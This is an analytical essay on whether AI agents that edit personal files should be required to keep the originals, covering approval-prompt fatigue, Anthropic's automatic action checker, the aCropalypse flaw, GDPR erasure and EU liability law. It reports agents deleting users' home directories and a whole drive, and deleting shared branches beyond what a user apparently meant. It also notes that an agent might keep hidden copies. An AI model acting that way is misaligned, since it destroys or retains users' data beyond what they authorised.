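The best estimate of $q$ comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task with the agent. In each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

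If 10 of the 3,000 edits were harmful, a user with the same success rate would stop one or two of them. Saved copies would do better if the user later noticed at least two of the ten in time.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than people protecting their own photographs. The fall from 17% to 5% fits habit, but it may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its own product. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous. A prompt to approve overwriting `ledger.txt` doesn't show that two of the payments will be wrong, so the rate for damaged content could be even lower than 13.6%.

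Real use shows a similar pattern. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62% of users have switched off the prompts for a session or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A plan gives them something to judge, and it comes up once instead of hundreds of times. Showing users one plan and saving copies of the files it covers would probably make better use of their attention than prompting them for each file.

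### An automatic check in place of the user

Anthropic addresses habitual approval with "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most personal and team plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

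Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers were given. Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it still lets 11% through.

Adding a person to the check would hardly have helped. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. The other 110, about one in ten of the total, would have passed both. The check also evaluates actions, so it may not flag an ordinary save that puts a false figure into a ledger. A saved copy could help in both cases, as long as the agent can't delete it.

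### How many actions need a prompt

Few actions that agents take in practice seem irreversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models, and found that 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for permission only before such actions would ask about eight times in a job of 1,000 actions.

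That rate may be too low for agents that edit personal files. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where version control is common. Claude itself classified the actions one at a time, and a classifier that can't tell whether a copy exists may treat overwriting a photograph as a routine step. Waghmare and Sufi's much higher figure, more than half, was a share of the available tools that change something, not of agents' actions.

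Saving a copy first makes many edits restorable, so the software can ask for confirmation only before actions that a copy can't reverse. Anthropic describes a case from its own records in which one question would have settled what the user wanted. The user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent gave the command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

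People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In the autonomy study, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works only if they can reverse what the agent did before they stopped it, which is another reason to save copies.

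Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company sells agents and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but its data support the point. The objection applies less to a requirement to save copies, because the user doesn't have to do anything until something goes wrong.

### Clutter

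Saved copies can also take up the user's attention. If an agent puts each original beside the edited version, a library of 15,000 photographs becomes one of 30,000, and every search returns both versions of each match. With documents, the user may open the wrong version, correct it and send it to someone. The copies could also confuse the agent. GPT-5.4 did better in Microsoft's editing test when the researchers removed irrelevant documents, and an old draft of the document being edited is probably more distracting than an unrelated file.

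Cheap storage makes this worse. Santry and colleagues observed that when space is short, people regularly go through their files and delete what they don't need. When there is plenty of space, old versions pile up, and after a few weeks or months users are unlikely to remember why they kept them. Santry and colleagues give no measurements for this, but it fits Marshall's finding that people mostly neglect their digital files.

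Psychologists use the term "digital hoarding" for keeping so many files that it leads to disorder or distress. The term mainly describes people who can't bring themselves to delete things. Automatic copies are a different problem, because the user never chose to keep them and may not know they exist. They could still make matters worse for someone who already finds deleting difficult, since each copy is one more file to decide about.

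Good design can prevent most of the clutter. Versionfs hides old versions from normal file listings, and in Elephant the user sees one file and can ask for it as it stood at a given time. If the software also deletes the copies on a fixed date, the user never has to sort through them.

Hidden copies can put a user's other files at risk, however. A user whose storage is full may delete family videos without knowing that 60 gigabytes of saved copies are the cause. A full cloud account can also stop new photographs from uploading, which leaves them without any backup. The software should therefore show how much space the saved copies use and when it will delete them, and offer to move them elsewhere.

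### Where cost is a serious objection

Storage cost is no reason to delete the originals of text documents, spreadsheets and most other office files. Even twenty full copies of a 5-megabyte report with pictures take up 100 megabytes, or about a quarter of a cent's worth of disk.

Keeping original photographs for a month or a year costs little, but it can be a nuisance for someone near the limit of a storage plan. It is also a problem on a laptop with little free space, since 60 gigabytes is nearly a quarter of a 256-gigabyte drive.

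The objection is strongest for video. Someone with 80 hours of 4K footage has about 1.8 terabytes, which only just fits Apple's 2-terabyte plan. If an agent re-encodes all of it at the same size, keeping the originals requires the 6-terabyte plan, which costs an extra $20 a month, or $240 a year. The same space on a disk costs about $50. Video editors often avoid this by leaving the footage untouched and storing their cuts as instructions, and an agent can do the same.

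Keeping the original of a large file can require little extra storage. A database may take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a program that updates one entry usually changes only a few blocks, so the old and new versions can share the rest.

The hardest case is when a user asks the agent to compress videos because the disk is full. Keeping the originals then temporarily defeats the purpose of the task. If the agent shrinks the 1.8 terabytes to 0.6, the user needs 2.4 terabytes until the saved copies expire, and would have to pay for a month of the larger plan. A phone with 5 gigabytes free can't hold a second copy of a 22.5-gigabyte video. The agent can offer to move the original to another device first, or ask whether the user is willing to lose it. That question is one of the few prompts a user has good reason to read carefully.

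## When does keeping the original do harm?

Keeping the original does harm when the user asked for the edit in order to destroy something. For example, a tenant might ask an agent to black out the identity number on a payslip before she sends it to a landlord. A woman who has just left her partner might ask an agent to delete the intimate pictures of her from their shared laptop. The secretary of a tennis club might ask an agent to remove a former member from 40 files because the member asked the club to erase her data.

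The tenant probably wants to keep the full payslip, so she only needs the number removed from the copy she sends. But the people who asked for changes to the pictures and the club's files don't want the originals kept, so an agent required to keep them would fail at the task.

A kept original can leak, and a leak is as irreversible as a deletion, which people usually cite as the reason to keep originals. A low-impact penalty can give an agent a reason to keep a hidden copy, which is especially dangerous because the owner thinks the content is gone. If the files are private pictures, she may sell the laptop or lend it to someone, which she would never do if she knew they were still on it.

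### The aCropalypse flaw

In March 2023, owners of Google's Pixel phones learned that screenshots they had cropped might still contain what they had cut out. The security researchers Simon Aarons and David Buchanan named the flaw aCropalypse. It affected Markup, a screenshot editor that Google had included on the phones since 2018.

When a user cropped a screenshot, Markup wrote the new image over the old file without emptying it first. The cropped image was usually smaller, so the end of the original remained after it. Trail of Bits' *How to avoid the aCropalypse* (2023) examines a sample file of about a megabyte, in which roughly the last third is left over from the original.

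The vulnerability arose because Markup kept opening files in mode `w` after Android changed what that mode did. Up to Android 9, `w` emptied a file before the program wrote to it. From Android 10, released in 2019, a program had to use `wt` for that, with the "t" standing for truncation. SecurityWeek's *Google Pixel Vulnerability Allows Recovery of Cropped Screenshots* reports that Google documented the change only in 2021, after someone filed a bug report.

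Ordinary software can't open the leftover data as a picture. The screenshots were PNG files, which save space by describing parts of an image as repeats of earlier parts, and the new image had overwritten the earliest parts. But the compressed data is divided into blocks, each starting with its own decoding table. Buchanan's program looked for the start of a surviving block, put 32 kilobytes of filler in place of the missing data, and decoded everything from there to the end. This recovered all but the top of the picture.

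9to5Google's *Pixel Markup vulnerability lets some screenshots be un-redacted, un-cropped* describes a demonstration with a screenshot from a bank's app. The user cropped it to show only a payment card, blacked out the card number with Markup's pen and posted the result. A program then recovered about 80% of the full screenshot. The card number was legible because the posted file still contained data from before both edits.

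Buchanan also searched his own old messages on Discord, a chat service. The worst result, by his account quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Pixel Screenshots Are Vulnerable to Revealing Cropped and Edited Areas*, was a cropped eBay confirmation he had posted to show what he had bought. The file still contained his full postal address.

Days after the announcement, researchers found the same flaw in two Windows programs.

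| Program | Affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Markup | Pixel 3 and later phones | The March 2023 update |
| Snip & Sketch, Windows 10 | Every version before 10.2008.3001.0 | That version |
| Snipping Tool, Windows 11 | Every version before 11.2302.20.0 | That version |
| The older Snipping Tool, Windows 10 and earlier | Not affected | No fix needed |

Accounts differ on how long the Pixel flaw lasted. Buchanan said about five years, while an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Pixel Bug Lets You 'Uncrop' the Last Four Years of Screenshots* gave four. If the change in Android 10 caused the flaw, it lasted about three and a half years.

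Google's *Pixel Update Bulletin* (2023) rates the flaw's severity as "High". Microsoft's *CVE-2023-28303 Windows Snipping Tool Information Disclosure Vulnerability* rates the Windows version "Low", because it arises only when someone saves an edited picture over an existing file. Microsoft's example is a bank statement with the account number cropped out. Agents routinely save over existing files, although the scripting tools they commonly use empty the file before writing to it.

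The flaw went unnoticed for years because image viewers ignore any data after the end of the first picture. In August 2022 a user told Google that the cropping tool was writing "junk data" into files. *The Acropalypse vulnerability in Windows Snip and Sketch, lessons for developer-centered security* (Bentham's Gaze, 2023) reports that people didn't at first recognise the problem as severe. Cloudflare (2023) warns that any image format could in theory have the same weakness if software ignores data after the end of the picture.

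An update couldn't repair pictures that people had already shared. Many social networks, including Twitter, reprocess uploaded images, which removes the leftover data. Discord began to do this only in January 2023. AntiCropalypse (2023), a page for a tool that helped Discord users deal with vulnerable images, reports that from 31 March Discord also stripped the leftover data from old uploads. This didn't remove it from copies that other people had already downloaded.

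aCropalypse was an accident, so it isn't evidence that a deliberate, separate store of saved copies would leak. It does show the danger of leaving old content inside the edited file, where it goes to everyone who receives that file. Some software does this on purpose. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) describes a reversible crop in which a picture of 4,000 by 6,000 pixels displays as 2,800 by 4,400. Almost half the picture is hidden, but all of it is still in the file. That is convenient for a family album and disastrous for the payslip. A provenance manifest with a thumbnail of the earlier version carries a smaller risk of the same kind.

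### What a saved copy exposes

Keeping the original gives an intruder more information only if the edit removed something. An intruder who has the brightened version of a beach photograph learns nothing more from the darker one. But a store of originals gathers everything the owner chose to crop, black out or delete in one place, so an intruder looking for secrets would start there.

Disk encryption stops most thieves who take a locked laptop, but it does little against an abusive partner, who may know the passcode or share the cloud account. A store of originals that only the user can empty protects well against a careless agent, but anyone logged in as the user can open it. In the shared-laptop example, the partner could restore the pictures with the same button that other people use to undo mistakes.

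A court can order someone to produce a file only if the file still exists. If the agent's provider holds the copy, the court can order the provider to produce it. Courts can also stop scheduled deletion. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The company had to keep preserving new logs until September.

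The edit log needs the same care as the copies. An entry such as "blacked out the identity number in line 4" is harmless, but a log that stores the old content, as OPENDEV's does, would contain the number itself.

### Storage limits and the right to erasure

The storage limitation rule in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data (information about an identifiable person) in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. A saved copy serves the purpose of recovery from mistakes, but only for a limited time.

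Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. But the tennis club could still keep a record that it needs for a legal claim or that another law obliges it to keep. So if a European law required agents to keep originals and didn't mention erasure requests, a provider could cite that law to refuse them.

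The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so the woman deleting her pictures has no duties under it. If her former partner only keeps such pictures privately, he has none either, and she can't use the GDPR to make him erase them, although other laws may help her. A company that supplies the means for household activities must still comply.

Responsibility depends mainly on who is the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A *processor* handles data on the controller's behalf.

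| Who uses the agent | Saved copy on the user's own computer | Saved copy on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| A person at home | Nobody has GDPR duties while the use stays purely personal | The provider has duties, but its role is unclear |
| A club or company | The club or company is responsible as controller | The club or company is the controller, and the provider is normally its processor |

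The most detailed guidance for organisations is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published in February 2026. It recommends imagining people in place of the agent. If an office assistant would have done the work, the organisation is responsible for it. If an outside travel agency would have done it, the agency is a data processor, and so is a company that provides an agent as a service. An agent that runs entirely on the organisation's own machines raises no further question of responsibility.

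The home user is the harder case, because the right to erasure applies against a controller and the user is exempt. The provider could argue that it only processes data for the user, which would leave other people with no controller to complain to. But under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, deciding how long to store data is a controller's role. A provider that keeps every customer's originals for a period it chooses therefore looks more like a controller than a processor. In that case, a stranger whose face appears in a saved copy could ask the provider to erase it, though the provider might struggle to find the picture.

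AEPD recommends that organisations set strict deletion deadlines for each category of data and make sure that people can exercise their right to erasure over an agent's memory and logs as well. It also recommends that they consider ways of reversing an agent's actions, for instance when the agent can modify personal data. Keeping copies for reversal can conflict with deletion, but the two aims are compatible if those copies have their own deletion deadlines and erasure requests also cover them.

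Other regulators have been more general. The ICO, the UK's regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026. The new risks it lists include unclear controller and processor roles and greater difficulty for people exercising their rights. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* says the ICO doesn't intend the report as guidance. The EU's data protection supervisor has also assessed agents and, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, thinks the rules need to be flexible.

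### Four remedies and where they fail

People who favour keeping originals have four main replies to these objections. Each helps in some cases and fails in others.

| Remedy | Number blacked out on a payslip | Intimate pictures deleted | Data removed at someone's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention period | Fails if the old version is in the file she sends | Fails until the period ends | Fails if the period outlasts the legal deadline |
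| Encrypted copy whose key is later destroyed | Works if the recipient never gets the key | Fails until someone destroys the key | Works once the club destroys every relevant key |
| Copy only on the user's device | Works if the copy is outside the file she sends | Fails if the partner can unlock the device | Fails, because the club still has the data |
| Command for permanent deletion | Little use, because she wants to keep the full payslip | Works if it reaches every copy | Works if it reaches every copy |

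Even a short retention period can conflict with a deletion request. Suppose the club receives the request on 1 June and the agent removes the member on 20 June. With a 30-day retention period, her data stays in the saved copies until 20 July. The GDPR normally gives the club one month to report what it has done about the request, so by 1 July it would have to explain why it still had her data. Regulators have tolerated some delay with backups that nobody uses, but keeping a copy that the secretary can restore with one click is harder to defend.

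Deleting saved copies after seven days would solve the club's problem, but much of the damage they are meant to repair goes unnoticed for longer than that. Seven days is also far too long for the woman whose partner uses the same laptop. Copies can also remain after the seven days are up, because a computer that is switched off can't delete them and a backup of the whole disk may keep them for years.

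**Encrypted copies.** The software can encrypt each saved copy with its own random key and store the key somewhere else. To destroy the copy, it destroys the key, which is only 32 bytes long if it has 256 bits. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need

$$\frac{2^{256}}{10^{18} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{51} \text{ years}$$

to try them all. This makes every duplicate of the encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in old backups. It also suits solid-state drives, which often write new data to a different place, so that overwriting a file may leave the old contents behind.

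The method requires a separate key for each file. If one key protects the whole store, the club can't erase one member's files without losing every other saved copy. The software also has to destroy every duplicate of the key, including any in a backup or a synced password manager. Encryption doesn't protect the copy from someone who can log in as the user while the key still exists, or from a court that orders the user or provider to decrypt it.

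If the original is saved only on the user's device, a break-in at the provider can't expose that copy, and a court can't order the provider to hand it over. But many agents, including Claude Cowork, run in the cloud, and the provider has to receive a file's content before the model can read it. Saving the original locally doesn't erase whatever the provider stored while the agent was working. It also doesn't protect the copy from a thief who knows the laptop's passcode, or from police who seize the laptop. A copy on the same disk also gives less protection against accidents, because it is lost if the disk fails.

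One remedy is a separate command for permanent deletion. The ordinary "delete" would still leave a saved copy, while "delete permanently" would destroy the file and every earlier copy. Only this one of the four remedies gives the woman what she asked for on the day she asked.

The command has to cover copies from earlier tasks. If an agent brightened one of the pictures in March and she deletes it in May, a copy from March may still exist under another name. The edit log has to link the two files, and the software should then erase the log entry if the entry itself reveals too much. The agent should also list any copies it can't remove, such as those in an online photo service's "recently deleted" folder.

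A user who doesn't know that saved copies exist won't know to use the command that deletes them. When someone asks an agent to delete intimate pictures or carry out an erasure request, the agent should therefore ask whether the deletion should be permanent.

The command also brings back the danger that saved copies were meant to remove. If a sub-agent with the wrong path could have used the command in July, it would have deleted the users' saved copies along with their home directories. AEPD lists permanent deletion among the actions that should need a person's approval first. The software could show the user the names and number of the files, then accept approval only from the user, through a step the agent can't control.

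A passcode can't establish who is at the keyboard. An abusive partner who knows it could permanently delete the photographs a woman has taken of her injuries. A waiting period before permanent deletion would give her time to recover them, but it would also give him time to recover intimate pictures she had deleted. The software can't distinguish between these two situations. A copy of the evidence in an account he can't open would protect her better than any setting on the shared laptop.

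## What does the law require now, and what rules could be added?

No general law in the European Union or the United States requires an AI agent to keep the originals of a private person's files. Brokers and drug companies must keep earlier versions of certain records, but only under rules specific to their industries. From 9 December 2026, EU law will entitle people to compensation when defective software destroys or corrupts their private data. A company can often avoid paying by restoring the files for free, so it will have a reason to keep copies even though the law doesn't require it.

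### Compensation for lost files in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. To hold a manufacturer liable under either law, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

The old product liability law left it unclear whether software was a product (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The new law treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and counts a company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, so a hobbyist who publishes such an agent is not liable under this law. A company that builds the same code into a paid product is liable for its defects.

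The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also adds the "destruction or corruption of data" to the kinds of damage that people can claim for. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give the example of files deleted from a hard drive. Compensation includes the cost of recovering them. Corruption presumably includes an agent changing two payments in a ledger.

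The directive doesn't cover data used for work, "even if not exclusively so", though it does cover damage to a laptop used for both work and private life. The European Parliament and Council chose the stricter rule for data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Companies can't claim, because the directive protects only natural persons.

The table shows how these limits would apply to losses like those users reported in 2026 if they happened in the EU under the new law.

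| What the agent destroyed | Could the owner claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A family's photographs | Yes |
| A law professor's lecture notes | No, because they are for work |
| A car-rental software company's database | No, because the owner is a company |
| A home directory with family letters and client contracts | For the letters only |

The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* describes a photographer from Greece who asked Google's coding agent to delete a folder and lost a whole drive. Under the new directive, the photographer could claim for holiday pictures on such a drive but not for pictures taken for clients. A wedding picture that the photographer also used to advertise the business probably wouldn't be covered either.

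### Why a saved copy reduces the bill

The European Parliament and Council state in the recitals that losing data doesn't automatically cause a material loss if the victim can get it back at no cost. This could be because a backup exists, the victim can download the file again, or a company restores the data itself.

Suppose a company's agent deletes a folder of private letters. If the software saved copies and the user can restore them with a click, the company probably owes nothing. If a data-recovery specialist charges €300 to recover them, the company may owe €300. If the user has a backup from last Sunday, the claim covers only what was written since, so the user's own care saves the company money.

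This incentive is weak for the files that people miss most. The only picture of someone's grandmother, for example, has almost no market value. The directive covers all material losses, but it covers non-material losses, such as distress, only if national law compensates for them.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Keeping copies of 3,000 photographs, or 12 gigabytes, for 30 days costs about 6 cents at Apple's cloud price. Suppose an agent destroys the photographs in one job out of 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. Saving copies then pays for itself if

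$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times L > \$0.06, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L > \$600,$$

where $L$ is the average compensation for a destroyed collection. In a country that pays for the loss of irreplaceable pictures, $L$ might well exceed $600. Where courts award only the cost of new prints or a blank disk, it won't, and a company that looked only at its legal costs would save no copies.

### What the user would have to prove

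An agent is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, given its design, its instructions and how people can be expected to use it. Deleting a file doesn't by itself make it defective.

The July deletions would probably have met this test easily. Courts must presume a defect when an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, and the European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An agent deleting someone's home directory during a routine clean-up seems comparable, though the company could try to rebut the presumption.

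A changed payment in a ledger is much harder to prove. The user has to show that the old figure was different and that the agent changed it, which is difficult without the old version. Under the directive, the company must disclose relevant evidence if the user makes a plausible case, and the court presumes a defect if the company doesn't. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link when proving it would be excessively difficult and the user shows that it is likely. The user doesn't have to explain how the model works.

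But disclosure doesn't help if nobody has the evidence. A user has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and up to ten years after the product came on the market. A copy that the software deletes after 30 days will often be gone long before the claim expires. An edit log with a hash of the original would at least let the user prove that an old printout or emailed copy is genuine, if it survives as the same file. (A scan of the printout would have a different hash.)

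A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so a company can't escape liability entirely by advising users to keep backups, as Anthropic does. But a court may reduce compensation if the user was also at fault. The example in the recitals is a person who negligently failed to install an update. The courts would have to decide whether it is also negligent to have no backup, or to switch off the sandbox as many of the July users did.

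Under Article 7, a product isn't defective just because a better one is on the market, so users also can't win just by pointing to a competitor with a better undo feature. The better product could still help shape what the public expects, and those expectations will probably rise if most agents start saving copies.

### The December deadline

The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May changed this from 9 December.) An agent released in November stays under the old law, even if the loss happens after the new rules take effect, unless the company substantially modifies it. A software update can count as a substantial modification if it makes the product riskier and changes what it does in a way the company hadn't foreseen in its risk assessment. Courts will have to decide whether putting a new model into an existing app meets that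 definition.

Many countries will miss the deadline for writing the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only three of the 27 member states as having done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. On 4 December, Januschewsky could still find only a ministry's draft in Austria.

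This delay affects users because a directive normally binds private companies only through national law. A user in a country that is late in passing that law can't rely on the directive alone to sue an agent's maker. Judges there have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a statute from the 1980s may be hard to interpret as covering deleted files.

With a few exceptions, countries may not set a higher or lower level of protection than the directive does. They can still decide, for example, how much a lost photograph is worth. The law firm Reed Smith expects compensation for non-material losses to keep varying from country to country.

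Some members of the European Parliament want to go further. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for new rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided. For files, the clearest gap is business data. A shopkeeper whose agent destroys her accounting files has to rely on her contract or on national rules about fault.

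### Terms of service and US law

Contracts usually leave the user with the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive wouldn't change that, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. Consumer terms tend to do the same. Recent versions of OpenAI's US terms offer the service "as is" and exclude liability for lost data. They also cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 or the last twelve months' fees, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240.

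Such a cap has no effect on a claim under the EU directive, because Article 15 forbids companies to limit or exclude this liability by contract. The cap matters much more in the United States. Courts there have traditionally applied strict product liability to physical goods and disagree about whether it covers software. They also often refuse compensation for financial loss when nobody was hurt and nothing physical was damaged. Some state laws limit what a contract can exclude, particularly for gross negligence, but a user who lost only files would have a difficult case.

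Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, contains something closer to a right to undo errors in electronic transactions. Suppose a customer ordering from a shop's automated system types 100 lamps instead of 10. If the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the effect of the order. She must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the lamps, and not have benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

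The rule covers mistakes that a person makes while dealing with somebody else's automated system, and it only releases her from a transaction, so it doesn't help someone whose own agent deletes a tax return. Even if the customer's own agent ordered the 100 lamps, the rule might not apply, because she didn't make the error herself.

Section 10's design is still worth borrowing. A shop without a confirmation page bears the risk of its customers' typing errors, so most shops have a good reason to add one even though the section doesn't require it. A similar rule for agents would let companies choose whether to offer undo, and make those that don't pay for files their agents destroy.

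US politicians have concentrated on dangers other than the loss of users' files. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan group of senators who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The senators are mainly concerned about misuse and cyberattacks by rogue agents.

### Logs and official guidance

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions, policing and some safety-critical products. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Its provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

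An agent that tidies a family's folders isn't high-risk, but the same agent probably is if a company uses it to rank job applicants. Even then, the log has to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but it doesn't need to contain the old text of a CV that the agent rewrote. These duties were due to start in August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, delayed them to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring.

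Under the liability directive, a court should presume that a product is defective if the law requires it to keep logs and it can't. But this will seldom help someone who has lost private files, because the high-risk systems subject to the logging duty are used mostly by employers, banks and public bodies, whose data the directive doesn't cover.

Official guidance on agents isn't binding, but it gives more attention to reversibility. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as one factor in judging risk, and suggests human approval before irreversible steps such as permanently deleting data. The same month, NIST's centre for AI standards asked the public how to secure agents, and included a question about rolling back unwanted actions. These two documents and the Spanish regulator's guidance treat reversibility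 as a matter of risk management, and none tells companies to save a copy of every file before an agent edits it.

### Four possible rules

**A universal duty** would require every agent to save the original before every change, and nobody could switch this off. The case for it is that neither the agent nor the user knows which files will matter later. Copying needs no judgement, takes little time or storage for most files, and preserves the original even when nobody notices the damage. The rule would also protect people who never read their settings.

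Few people, if any, appear to support a law requiring AI agents to keep the originals of private files they edit. Rules for brokers come fairly close, but they cover only the brokers' business records. Zhong and colleagues propose that file systems preserve originals, but as an engineering improvement rather than a law.

**A default with a time limit** would have the software save originals automatically and delete them after a fixed period, unless the user turned this off. This respects owners' right to destroy their own files and protects the many people who neglect their backups. The expiry limits storage costs and conflict with privacy law. Claude Code's checkpoints and Apple's store of deleted photos already work roughly like this. A legal rule would extend the practice to agents that currently rely on an approval prompt.

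The option to turn off copies is the rule's weak point. The agent must not be able to use it, and a company shouldn't be able to get round the rule with a button that offers to "free up 60 GB". An employer might also turn off copies for a whole office, so people could lose work without having chosen to go without copies.

A **graded duty** would make the software's obligations depend on how recoverable the action is. Waghmare and Sufi give the most detailed version, with five classes of reversibility. Official guidance from Singapore and Spain, and OpenAI's Model Spec, support a similar approach in looser terms. The main attraction of a graded duty is that the software would make copies and ask for the user's attention only when an action needs them.

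The scheme addresses some obvious ways of evading such a rule. An action the software doesn't recognise counts as irreversible. An action with several effects is classed by the most serious of them. If an edit counts as restorable because a copy was saved, its log entry must include a reference to that copy.

The scheme can't ensure that people classify actions correctly, as Sufi's disagreements with the draft labels show. If the law placed burdens on tools in the higher classes, companies would also have a reason to put their own tools in the lower ones.

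**Imposing no duty** would leave backup to the user or the operating system, roughly as the law does now. A reasonable argument for this is that one good backup protects files from agents' mistakes as well as from spilled coffee, theft and human error. If every agent kept its own store of originals, a user with five agents would have five collections of sensitive files to protect. Agents are also improving quickly, so a law written around the failures of 2026 could remain in force after those failures have stopped.

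Marshall found that the backup often doesn't exist, which weakens the argument. The EU directive will make some companies pay for the loss, but payment won't restore the photographs.

### The same three requests

Suppose someone gives an agent three requests over a weekend.

The first is "sort my photos". The agent moves her 3,000 unsorted photos into a folder for each year. Two photos from different cameras are both named `IMG_2041.jpg`, so when the agent moves the second into the 2019 folder, it overwrites the first. Moving the other 2,998 doesn't change the pictures, and a log of their old locations is enough to put them back.

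The second is "fix the page numbers in my notes", because she has bought a new edition of the book they refer to. The agent writes out the whole document again, correcting the page numbers but accidentally changing a quotation. She finds the mistake five months later.

The third is "permanently delete this scan", and the scan shows her passport.

| Rule | Sort my photos | Fix the page numbers in my notes | Permanently delete this scan |
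|---|---|---|---|
| Universal duty | Saves the overwritten picture, but may copy 12 GB of files that only moved | Saves the quotation | Fails, because a copy must remain |
| Default with a 30-day limit | Saves the picture if she notices within 30 days and the feature is on | The copy has expired | Works if the request also removes earlier copies |
| Graded duty | Logs the moves and copies only the picture about to be overwritten | Depends on the retention period | Asks her once, then deletes |
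| No duty | The picture is lost unless another service has it | The quotation is lost unless another service has it | Deletes the scan, though backups may still hold it |

Lawmakers could write a universal duty carefully enough to avoid copying the 12 gigabytes. The aim is to preserve originals, and a photograph that has only moved still exists, so the software would need to log the move but not copy the file. A universal duty would still conflict with the third request, however carefully it was written. An exception for deletions the user asks for would solve the problem, but the rule would then no longer be universal.

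The notes show that 30 days may be the wrong retention period for text. A rule could set a longer period for small files and a shorter one for video, which costs more to store. Privacy is a reason not to make the longer period compulsory, since a short document can be far more sensitive than an hour of video.

The graded duty looks best in the first column, but only if the software detects the name conflict before it moves the file. A classifier that checks only the command, "move," would log the action, and the picture would be lost.

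The second and third rules could be very similar in practice. A default of asking before permanent deletion is already partly graded, and a graded duty needs a default retention period for its copies. The main difference is that users decide through their settings under the default rule, while whoever classifies the actions decides under the graded rule.

### Who would have to comply

A duty needs somebody to carry it out, and there are three candidates.

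The **model developer** shapes the agent's behavior through training but often has no control over the user's files. Many companies build products on the same model, and anyone can run an open-weight model without telling its developer. Training also cannot guarantee that a copy of the original file exists.

The **application** is the program that carries out the model's commands, such as Cowork or Cursor. Its maker can design it to detect when a task starts and block an edit until it has saved a copy of the original. It can also ask the user whether "delete" means "delete permanently". It can't catch every change, though, because a script may start other programs that change files on their own.

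The **operating system** handles every change to files on the computer, including those made by scripts. It can also store copies where the agent has no permission to delete them. But it can't distinguish the agent's edits from the user's unless the application gives the agent a separate identity, and it doesn't receive instructions such as a user's request to permanently delete a passport scan. Edits that an agent makes directly in a cloud service also don't pass through the computer's operating system.

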